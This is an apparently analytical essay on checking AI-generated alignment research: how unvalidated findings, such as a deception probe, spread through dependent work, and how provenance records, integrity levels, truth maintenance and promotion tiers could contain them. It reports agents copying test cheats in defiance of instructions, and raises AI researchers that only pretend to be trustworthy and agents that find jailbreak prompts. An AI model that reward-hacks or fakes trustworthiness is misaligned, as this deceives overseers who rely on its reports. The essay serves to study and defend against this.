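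A reviewer who checks only the cited studies will find nothing wrong. To find the problem, they would have to ask where the monitor's design came from, who made the labels behind the deception score, and how the team chose the five studies. They can get answers only if someone recorded them. The last question is the easiest to forget because the five studies didn't use the probe.

All three statements depend on one unvalidated probe, though they look like separate reasons to believe the model is honest. The rule against basing a top-tier decision on a single finding therefore also has to cover statements that share a hidden source.

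### How a long argument loses reliability

Suppose an argument depends on 20 unvalidated findings, each with an independent 5% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true, and so that the argument is sound, is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If any finding is false, the conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but the laboratory would have no good grounds for believing it.

A 5% error rate is also optimistic. At the 30% rate used in earlier examples, the chance that all 20 findings are true is less than one in a thousand. For the whole argument to be 95% reliable, each finding could have at most about a 0.26% chance of error.

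A follow-on paper may depend on twenty things being right, including the labels, the grader, the code that selects the data and the claim that a setting from one model suits another. The author may cite only three of them.

Redundancy helps a great deal. If two independent findings support each step and either would be enough, a step fails only when both are false. The chance of that is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But a fault in a shared dataset can make both findings false. In the last row of the table, each step has its own dataset with a 4% chance of such a fault, and the two findings' other errors are independent.

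| Support for each of the 20 steps | Chance that a step fails | Chance that all 20 hold |
|---|---|---|
| One finding | 5% | 36% |
| Two independent findings | 0.25% | 95% |
| Three independent findings | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| Two findings that share a dataset | 4% | 44% |

The second finding raises the chance of success from 36% to 95% if it is independent, but only to 44% if it shares a source with the first. The write-up of the extra work looks the same in both cases.

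If all 20 steps of the argument used one dataset, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that they all hold would be about 96% rather than 44%. But as with the ten papers that shared an assumption, more findings from the same source can't remove the remaining risk.

*MemDoctor* (2026) measured how stored errors affect later answers in agents that answer questions from stored records. When the researchers put wrong values into an agent's memory, its failure rate rose by 68 percentage points if no other record contained the right answer, but by only 10 points if other records or images still supported it. Remembering facts from a dialogue is much simpler than research, but independent evidence made a large difference here.

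### Retracted trials in medical guidelines

Medicine has the best measurements of how bad evidence affects the conclusions built on it. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (the VITALITY study), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) traced citations of 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from them. They then repeated 3,902 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, with and without the retracted trials.

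Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses. In 16.0%, the result gained or lost statistical significance. At least one result changed substantially in 68 reviews, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews.

One review pooled four trials comparing two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, and found no clear difference in how many dominant follicles (the ones likely to release an egg) they produced. Without the one retracted trial, the other three showed slightly more dominant follicles with letrozole. A 2019 guideline that referred to this review recommended against using letrozole's class of drugs alone, on the grounds that they had no benefit over clomiphene. The recommendation may still be right, since follicle counts don't measure pregnancies, but it has lost part of its support.

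A flawed trial can clearly get through a respectable review and into advice that doctors follow. But more than 90% of the pooled results kept their direction, mostly because a typical meta-analysis contained one retracted trial among about six. The odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with ten studies as in those with twenty or more.

The study may overstate some of the harm. A retracted trial isn't necessarily wrong, and a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result, as one of the study's examples does. On the other hand, the study missed guidelines in other languages and those that cited the trials directly.

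Adding studies would probably help alignment research less than it helps medicine. Medical trials at different hospitals involve different patients, so a fault in one trial doesn't usually affect the others. But twenty alignment studies might all use labels from the same probe, and errors in those labels could affect all twenty.

### What happens when agents share notes and code

There is little direct evidence about how errors spread among research agents. Nobody seems to have planted a false finding in a group of them and followed it through later studies. Part of the difficulty is that outsiders rarely get the material they would need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. *Beyond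 the Text* (2026) found only one platform that publishes AI-written papers with their code on a large scale.

The closest large experimental study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), concerns cheating on programming problems. It included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each problem had one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code specifically to pass a test, and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. Agents in a team could open a shared file with their teammates' previous submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

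Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Labelling the cheat "rejected" did not reliably prevent copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

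These results are a warning for any laboratory that plans to leave labelled but unvalidated code in a shared folder. But the numbers may not apply directly to research findings. The agents copied a cheat that they had been told not to use and could see had worked, whereas an agent that relies on a false finding thinks it is true. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The effect also mostly disappeared when a new agent took over a different problem with only the first agent's written notes. Of these new agents, 39% cheated, compared with 32% when the first agent hadn't seen a cheat.

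Studies of agents' memories address false beliefs more directly. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent could reliably solve without a memory but failed with one. In 52% of these cases, the agent had followed something in its memory, and in 20% the item was wrong. In one example, the agent had drawn a rule from a run whose record contradicted it. The study selected cases where memory did harm, and a language model classified them, so the percentages don't show how often memory misleads agents overall.

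Errors in code can also build up. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) had agents develop software in stages, each building on their earlier code. Problems carried over from earlier stages made up a growing share of Claude Opus 4.6's failures. In research that uses several agents, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that a substantial share of the errors in final reports came from one agent and passed through others uncorrected.

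These errors won't necessarily grow. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule can influence an agent's next attempts, which the agent then summarises into another faulty rule, but adds that this amplification isn't inevitable. A laboratory could measure it fairly cheaply by putting one false finding into the survey that its agents share and recording how many later studies rely on the finding, how many test it and how long it takes an agent to object.

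### When later work exposes the mistake

Many scientists would say that follow-on work corrects false findings. If a finding is wrong, the things people build on it won't work, and somebody will find out why. On this view, a laboratory that blocks follow-on work until it has checked every finding loses one of its best ways to catch errors.

Agents often catch errors in the tools and findings they rely on. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), research agents reported that a checking program supplied by their operator was incomplete and crashed, and another agent noticed that two benchmark files were identical. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a group of agents that caught and withdrew each other's overstated claims, and attributes this to a ground truth that none of them could corrupt. It also reports that agents had trusted some measuring instruments in configurations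 where nobody had validated them, which is the same mistake as with the probe.

Follow-on work can correct an error only if the failure is visible. A program crash is obvious, but a probe that misses a model's lies gives the same result as a perfect probe on an honest model, since both detect no lies.

The failure also has to come soon enough. Half of the retractions that Xu and colleagues studied took more than 21 months. Agents work much faster than medical researchers, which speeds up both correction and damage. Chen and colleagues' agent teams tried about 150 methods in two days. At that rate, a faulty metric that went unnoticed for a week would affect about 500. Warnings also work better early. After an honest teammate's warning in one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the system had already accepted it.

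Finally, someone has to be able to trace the failure to its source. If an argument has 20 premises and its prediction fails, at least one premise is false, but it could be any of them. A researcher will probably suspect the newest part first, and the probe may be years old by then. Agents may not look for the source at all. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) found that coding agents tended to follow what was in their memory without reassessing it for the current task. Some kept following it when the evidence conflicted with it, although this was the least common of the four problems the paper identified.

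An error may persist in the work that depends on it even after a public correction. Of the reviews that Xu and colleagues found, 38% were published after at least one of the trials they included had been retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites earlier research in which only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Before letting a tier 2 study go ahead without a prior check, a reviewer should therefore ask what its results would look like if the finding were false. A trial of the probe on known lies from a larger model would show a low detection rate within a day, and a faulty probe would be the obvious explanation. But a study that scores training methods with the probe's labels would still show a good score, so it needs either a replication first or a count of lies that doesn't use the probe.

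## Keeping the tiers apart and promoting findings

Keeping the tiers apart begins with a provenance record, which lists what a finding depends on and which checks it has passed. Without this record, a reviewer can't trace a mistake to its source. Someone has to write the record while the work is going on, because an agent starts each session afresh and can't explain last month's choices.

### A record for every finding

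In this invented example, an agent used the deception probe to pick out 4,000 training documents that seem to make models lie more. A second agent trained a model without them and reported that it lied half as often. The record for the second agent's finding could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Training without these 4,000 documents halves the false answers a model gives to questions it can answer |
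| Producer | The agent's model version, the date, and the surveys and forum posts it read |
| Source of the idea | The list of documents that the probe picked out |
| What the test used | 1,000 questions whose answers the model had already shown it knew, and two models trained from the same checkpoint |
| Attempts | Seven lists of documents, of which this was the best |
| Checks passed | A replication by another team, and a correct prediction about the company's main model |
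| Permitted uses | Up to tier 3, which covers changes to training |
| Expiry | The arrival of the next main model |

The record lists the source of the idea separately from what the test used, because a bad source can't affect a test that doesn't use it. It also includes the number of attempts, since the best of seven lists may have scored highest partly by luck.

Software should fill in most of these fields by logging every file, dataset and tool the agent opens, because the agent's own account may leave something out. The log will be far too long to read, so the agent should also list the few items that mattered, and a reviewer can compare that list with the log. If the log shows that a grader scored every answer and the agent never mentions it, the reviewer can ask why.

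### Biba's low-water mark

Computer security engineers worked on a similar problem in the 1970s. Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the US Air Force, which already had rules for protecting secrets and also wanted rules for keeping out bad data. One of his examples is a database of roads that many minor programs read, but that military logistics would depend on in an emergency.

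Biba gave every program and file an integrity level. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a lower-level file drops to that file's level and can then change only files at or below it. Biba proved that under this rule information can never reach a file with a higher level than the file it came from, however many programs pass it along. He also noted that some threats come from data that a malicious program produced or altered earlier. To catch these, a system has to know where information came from and the path it took, which is a reason to keep a provenance record.

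Biba set a file's level by how much damage its sabotage could do. A tier scheme has to rate uses and findings separately, because a use's tier depends on the possible damage, while a finding's level depends on the checks it has passed. Below, a level 3 finding has passed the checks that tier 3 requires. Under the low-water mark rule, a finding gets the lowest level among itself and everything it builds on.

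| Finding | Builds on | Level from its own checks | Level under the low-water mark | Level if only the test counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The probe detects lies | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. These documents make models lie more | A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C. Removing them halves lying | B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D. Removing them doesn't make models less capable | B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| E. Removal plus honesty training works better than either alone | C, D | 2 | 1 | 2 |

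All five findings end up at level 1, although other teams replicated four of them.

This also happens quickly in a larger body of research. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's findings are at the lowest level, and each new study uses five earlier findings picked at random. About 41% of the new studies drop to the lowest level. If the next round builds on those studies in the same way, 93% drop, and in the round after that, all but about two in a million do.

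In his MITRE report, Biba calls the rule's behaviour "rather disagreeable". A program's level can only fall until the program is restarted. Restarting wouldn't help research agents much, because an agent that begins each session by reading the same shared survey would drop again at once. Biba also considered a version in which the files' levels fall instead, and warned that careless use would leave everything at the lowest level. If every finding carries the same label, reviewers learn nothing from it and will soon ignore it.

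### Testing a claim directly

The solution is to let a finding from any source move to a higher tier, as long as someone tests it directly and the test doesn't depend on the unvalidated work. David Clark and David Wilson included a similar exception in their 1987 security model for businesses, which lets a certified procedure turn untrusted input into trusted data.

The last column of the table applies this rule by giving each finding the lowest of its own level and the levels of whatever its test used. The removal finding (C) returns to level 3, because its test counted false answers to questions with known answers, and the count would be the same even if the probe were worthless. Finding B stays at level 1, because the probe labelled every answer in both the original study and the replication.

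Only the claim that someone tested can move up a level. The claim that removing these documents halves lying is now at level 3. The explanation that these documents teach models to lie is still at level 1, because removing any 4,000 badly written documents might have worked just as well. This matters once someone uses the explanation to choose which documents to remove next.

The rule is harder to apply when a study's measuring tool was built from earlier work. Suppose the second agent had measured lying with a classifier trained on the probe's labels. The test would still look direct, and another team would get the same result. But the classifier would miss the same lies as the probe, so the measured improvement would be just as large if the removal reduced only the lies told on request. The finding therefore has to stay at level 1.

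In a less obvious version, the agent could count false answers properly but use the classifier to choose the 1,000 questions, picking the topics on which the classifier flagged the most lies. Each count would then be correct, but the questions would over-represent the kind of lie that the classifier can detect. So a reviewer has to ask how the team chose the cases as well as how it measured them.

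A laboratory can fix this by repeating the test with another tool or by validating the tool. If the probe passed a test on lies that models chose to tell, every finding measured with it could be promoted at the same time. Laboratories should therefore check shared tools early.

### When a premise turns out to be false

Somebody will eventually show that a finding in the records is false, and the laboratory will need to know what else depends on it. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle worked out how a computer program can track such dependencies. His system stores each belief with the reasons for it. A reason can require some beliefs to be "in", meaning they currently have support, and others to be "out". A belief is in as long as at least one of its reasons holds.

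When a belief loses its support, the system suspends every belief that relied on it, directly or through others. It then restores each suspended belief that still has a reason that doesn't depend on the belief itself. For example, a team might trust a benchmark because it ranks a certain method first, and trust the method because it comes first on the benchmark. If the outside evidence for both disappears, the system drops both, whereas a person might keep each because of the other.

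If someone withdraws the probe finding (A), the system also drops B but keeps C, D and E, whose tests didn't use the probe. If the agent had measured C with the probe's classifier, the system would drop C too, unless a separate count of false answers also supported it. B may still be right even though it is marked "out", and someone can test it again with a better tool.

Reasons that require a belief to be out are useful for conditions that might change. For example, an audit result could count only while nobody has shown that the model recognises the audit. If somebody shows this, the system withdraws every conclusion that relied on the audit, so nobody has to keep track of them.

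A laboratory that wanted this would have to record tools, datasets and metrics as beliefs, and training decisions and safety cases as conclusions. It would also have to record whether a conclusion needs both of two findings or only one of them, because a list of references doesn't show the difference. Someone would need the authority to reopen decisions, since a public correction often fails to reach the work that depends on it, as medical retractions show. The system can't find a dependence that nobody recorded. It also treats a finding as either supported or unsupported, but new evidence often only weakens a finding, so a reviewer would have to judge whether it is still good enough for each use.

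In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar policy for whole AI systems. Auditors would keep checking whether a system's safety case still holds, and would revoke the system's certification immediately if new evidence invalidated the safety case.

### The steps of a promotion

Promotion moves a finding to a higher tier after it passes that tier's checks. The team needs to choose the checks before it sees the results, because afterwards it can usually find a test that its finding would pass.

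1. Write down the claim and the intended use. For the removal finding, the claim might be "training the next main model without these documents will cut its false answers by at least 30%".
2. Fix the test in advance. The plan states the number of questions and training runs, and which results count as failure. An ambiguous result should count as one. Someone other than the producer keeps the plan.
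3. Choose a checker who is unlikely to share the producer's errors, which usually means a person or a different method rather than another copy of the same model.
4. Record the result, even if the finding fails.
5. Set an expiry, so that the permission ends when the models change.

People will be tempted to skip the fourth step. Suppose a check passes 10% of false findings and a team can keep resubmitting slightly altered versions. If the attempts are independent, a false finding has a better than even chance of passing within seven. A reviewer who can see the earlier failures can ask for a stricter test each time.

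For the top tier, at least one person should try to refute the claim. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against each safety case, and that evaluators read both, as in a trial. The term comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft. He wanted evaluators to concentrate on finding possible failures.

Clymer and colleagues would also require a new assessment whenever a developer wants to run a system for longer than its safety case covers, just as regulators in other industries renew certificates. The natural period for relying on a finding is the life of the model it was tested on. The result remains evidence about that model afterward, but applying it to a new model would require a new assessment.

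### Vouching for the researcher

A laboratory could avoid much of this work by establishing that the agent is trustworthy and then accepting what it reports. Clymer and colleagues call this a deference argument when it is used for safety decisions. AI advisors state that another system is safe, and the developer counts their opinion as evidence. The developer first has to show that the advisors are at least as reliable as the people who would otherwise decide, and that they consistently give their best judgement.

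Clymer and colleagues expect the advisors' competence to be easy to verify by watching them work. Verifying their honesty will probably require advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One option is to ask several advisors and rule out the reasons they might all be wrong together. This works only if the questions resemble the ones on which the developer has tested the advisors, but deference is most useful where the developer can't test anything.

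Joshua Clymer develops the idea in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). To test agents' competence, he suggests removing the safety research of 2024 from their training data and asking them to rediscover it. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such plans, asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could know that an AI's arguments were good. If a foundation's judges always gave the prize to the most reassuring essay, an AI trained on their verdicts wouldn't tell them they were wrong.

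Clymer replied that the leap can be made in small steps. An AI that faithfully does what a good researcher would do in three months could build and check one that does six months' work, and so on. He thinks that with steps this small, the main danger would be an AI that only pretends to be trustworthy, and that researchers can learn to detect and avoid this. Another commenter objected that developers who train away the signs of pretence mostly can't tell whether they have removed the pretence itself. Clymer agreed that the work would be tricky and need some paranoia, and added that the chain of three-month researchers was an illustration, not the method he expects people to use.

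Under a tier scheme, the claim that an agent's findings are reliable is itself a finding, and it needs validation before anyone relies on it. Validating it from the agent's track record would take many checks. To be 95% confident that the agent is wrong less than 1% of the time, a laboratory would need about 300 checked findings without a single error. For the 0.1% tolerance in the earlier release example, it would need about 3,000. At five researcher-days each, checking those would take one person nearly 70 years, and the laboratory will probably have replaced the model within months. The record would also cover only the kinds of finding that people can check.

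Vouching makes more sense for one kind of task at a time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expects that well before developers defer to AIs on everything, they will defer fully on some tasks and still control or check AI work on others. A laboratory might trust an agent to find bugs in code, where its record is long and easy to verify, but not to judge what a proxy shows about a more capable model. It could also use agents' records to decide whose findings to check first.

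### Condensing a body of research

Condensing a large body of research into a few new studies could also reduce how much people have to check, which is one aim of a proposal by Bowkis and colleagues. An agent would regularly produce this condensed set, called a "compactification". Its score would measure how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from it, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

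This fits the promotion procedure well, because the condensed studies are new experiments rather than summaries. If 400 papers reduce to six studies, people could repeat all six and promote the claims they test directly. They would still have to check whether the new studies used the same tools as the original papers.

The score rewards agreement with the original papers even where they share a mistake, and it could also hide exceptions. If a method works in 396 papers and fails in four, an agent that ignores the failures still predicts 99% of the conclusions correctly, but a safety case may depend on those four failures. A laboratory could reduce both problems by giving failures more weight and scoring predictions of experiments that nobody has run yet.

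### What researchers have tried

Agents' research has already gone through some of these steps, but the parts that would connect findings to one another are mostly untested.

| Part | Trials on AI-generated research |
|---|---|
| Fixing the plan in advance | Chen and colleagues froze each agent's mini-paper before training |
| Repeating results on other models | Chen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues did this for their agents' best methods |
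| Separate AI reviewers for separate questions | Kulkarni tried this for algorithms, not for alignment |
| Provenance records with levels, low-water marks and truth maintenance | Apparently none for alignment findings |
| Expiry and revocation | Proposed for safety cases |
| Deference arguments | Proposed |
| Condensing a body of research | Proposed |

Kulkarni gave different reviewer agents different jobs. One looked for gaps in the proof, another checked whether the result was new, and another checked whether the code matched the paper. The agents also had two kinds of evidence against the published algorithm in which they had found an error, the three-item counterexample to its proof and an audit showing that the code didn't provide the privacy it promised. These two checks were very unlikely to fail for the same reason. Kulkarni says that the reviewers improved the work substantially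 but can't guarantee that it is correct, and that experts still need to oversee it.

### Costs, lost labels and complacent reviewers

Expiry could take more staff time than any other part of the scheme. If a laboratory has 200 promoted findings and a new model every two months, and checking each finding takes one person five days, it needs 27 people working on checks full time. It would do better to let most permissions lapse and recheck a finding only when someone wants to use it again. Agents could first rerun the old test on the new model, and people would then look at the results that had changed.

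Labels also get lost when people summarise. Biba pointed out that controlling access to whole files can't protect part of a file. Similarly, a label on a paper doesn't help a reader who sees one sentence from it in a survey. Each claim therefore needs its own label, and a summary should take the lowest level among the claims it repeats. A claim without a label should count as level 1. Biba also warned that a one-off check of which files a program uses can become worthless if somebody renames the files. The earlier example had a similar problem when the probe's output was renamed a "deception rate", so the laboratory has to check levels each time someone uses a finding.

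Labels alone won't be enough, since some of Vaid's agents copied cheats labelled "rejected". Software for writing safety cases should therefore block citations of findings below level 4. Someone could get around this by paraphrasing a finding without citing it, but a reviewer can then ask why the claim has no source.

Complacency may be harder to prevent. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI might seem fine at first, making it easy to relax while the stakes rise. If agents improved until only 1% of their findings were false, a reviewer could check 100 in a row without finding an error, and would naturally begin to skim. Approval would mean very little in the case Clymer imagines, where a researcher still has to press "approve" but has agents completing 10,000 four-hour tasks a day.

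*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning, to see whether they would notice, but its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. In the closest attempt the author knows of, several interpretability teams examined a model that somebody had tampered with. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with agents' help. This would show which errors get through, but the searchers would know there was something to find. To test for complacency, a laboratory has to keep planting false findings in the ordinary queue after the agents improve. If one finding in ten is always planted, reviewers have a reason to keep looking.

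### Whether the scheme needs its own safety case

*Automation collapse* raises a deeper objection. It compares three ways of using AI to develop a method for building safe systems. In the first, people design the method and AI fills in the details. In the second, AI invents the method and people look only at how the resulting models perform in tests. In the third, AI invents the method and people check the AI's reasoning as well as the test results.

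The essay argues that inventing a method with AI and checking it only by its test results is less of a shortcut than it looks. The approach works only if the research agent, its environment and the tests would together expose an unsafe model. That setup is in effect a safety method designed by people, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other, including a safety case written before the research starts. The safety case would have to address known problems, such as agents exploiting systematic human errors, or a long series of steps that each look safe but are dangerous together.

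This objection applies to a promotion procedure that relies on fixed tests. It has little force in the lowest tiers, where mistakes do little harm and later experiments will often expose them, but it is right in the top tier. Someone has to argue that passing the checks makes a finding good enough to support a release, using evidence of what the checks catch and what they miss.

Checking the agents' reasoning as well would avoid the problem, but *Automation collapse* expects this to be hard and advises deciding in advance who will do it and what standard of evidence they will apply. Even evidence against a model can mislead reviewers. An agent could try paraphrases of a harmless prompt until one made the model misbehave. The result would look like natural misbehaviour, but it might show only that the model can be jailbroken. To recognise this, a reviewer would need to know how the agent found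 the prompt and how many it tried, so a provenance record should include both.

The essay also recommends asking whether less automation would be enough. Instead of letting an agent design whole experiments, a laboratory could train one model to rewrite conversations so that they provoke bad behaviour in another. This would be easier to analyse and contain, and weaker models might be good enough. A reply in the comments concedes that a simpler version won't always exist, and adds that it is hard to test whether less automation would be enough because nobody yet has a well-developed argument that people can recognise correct automated safety work.
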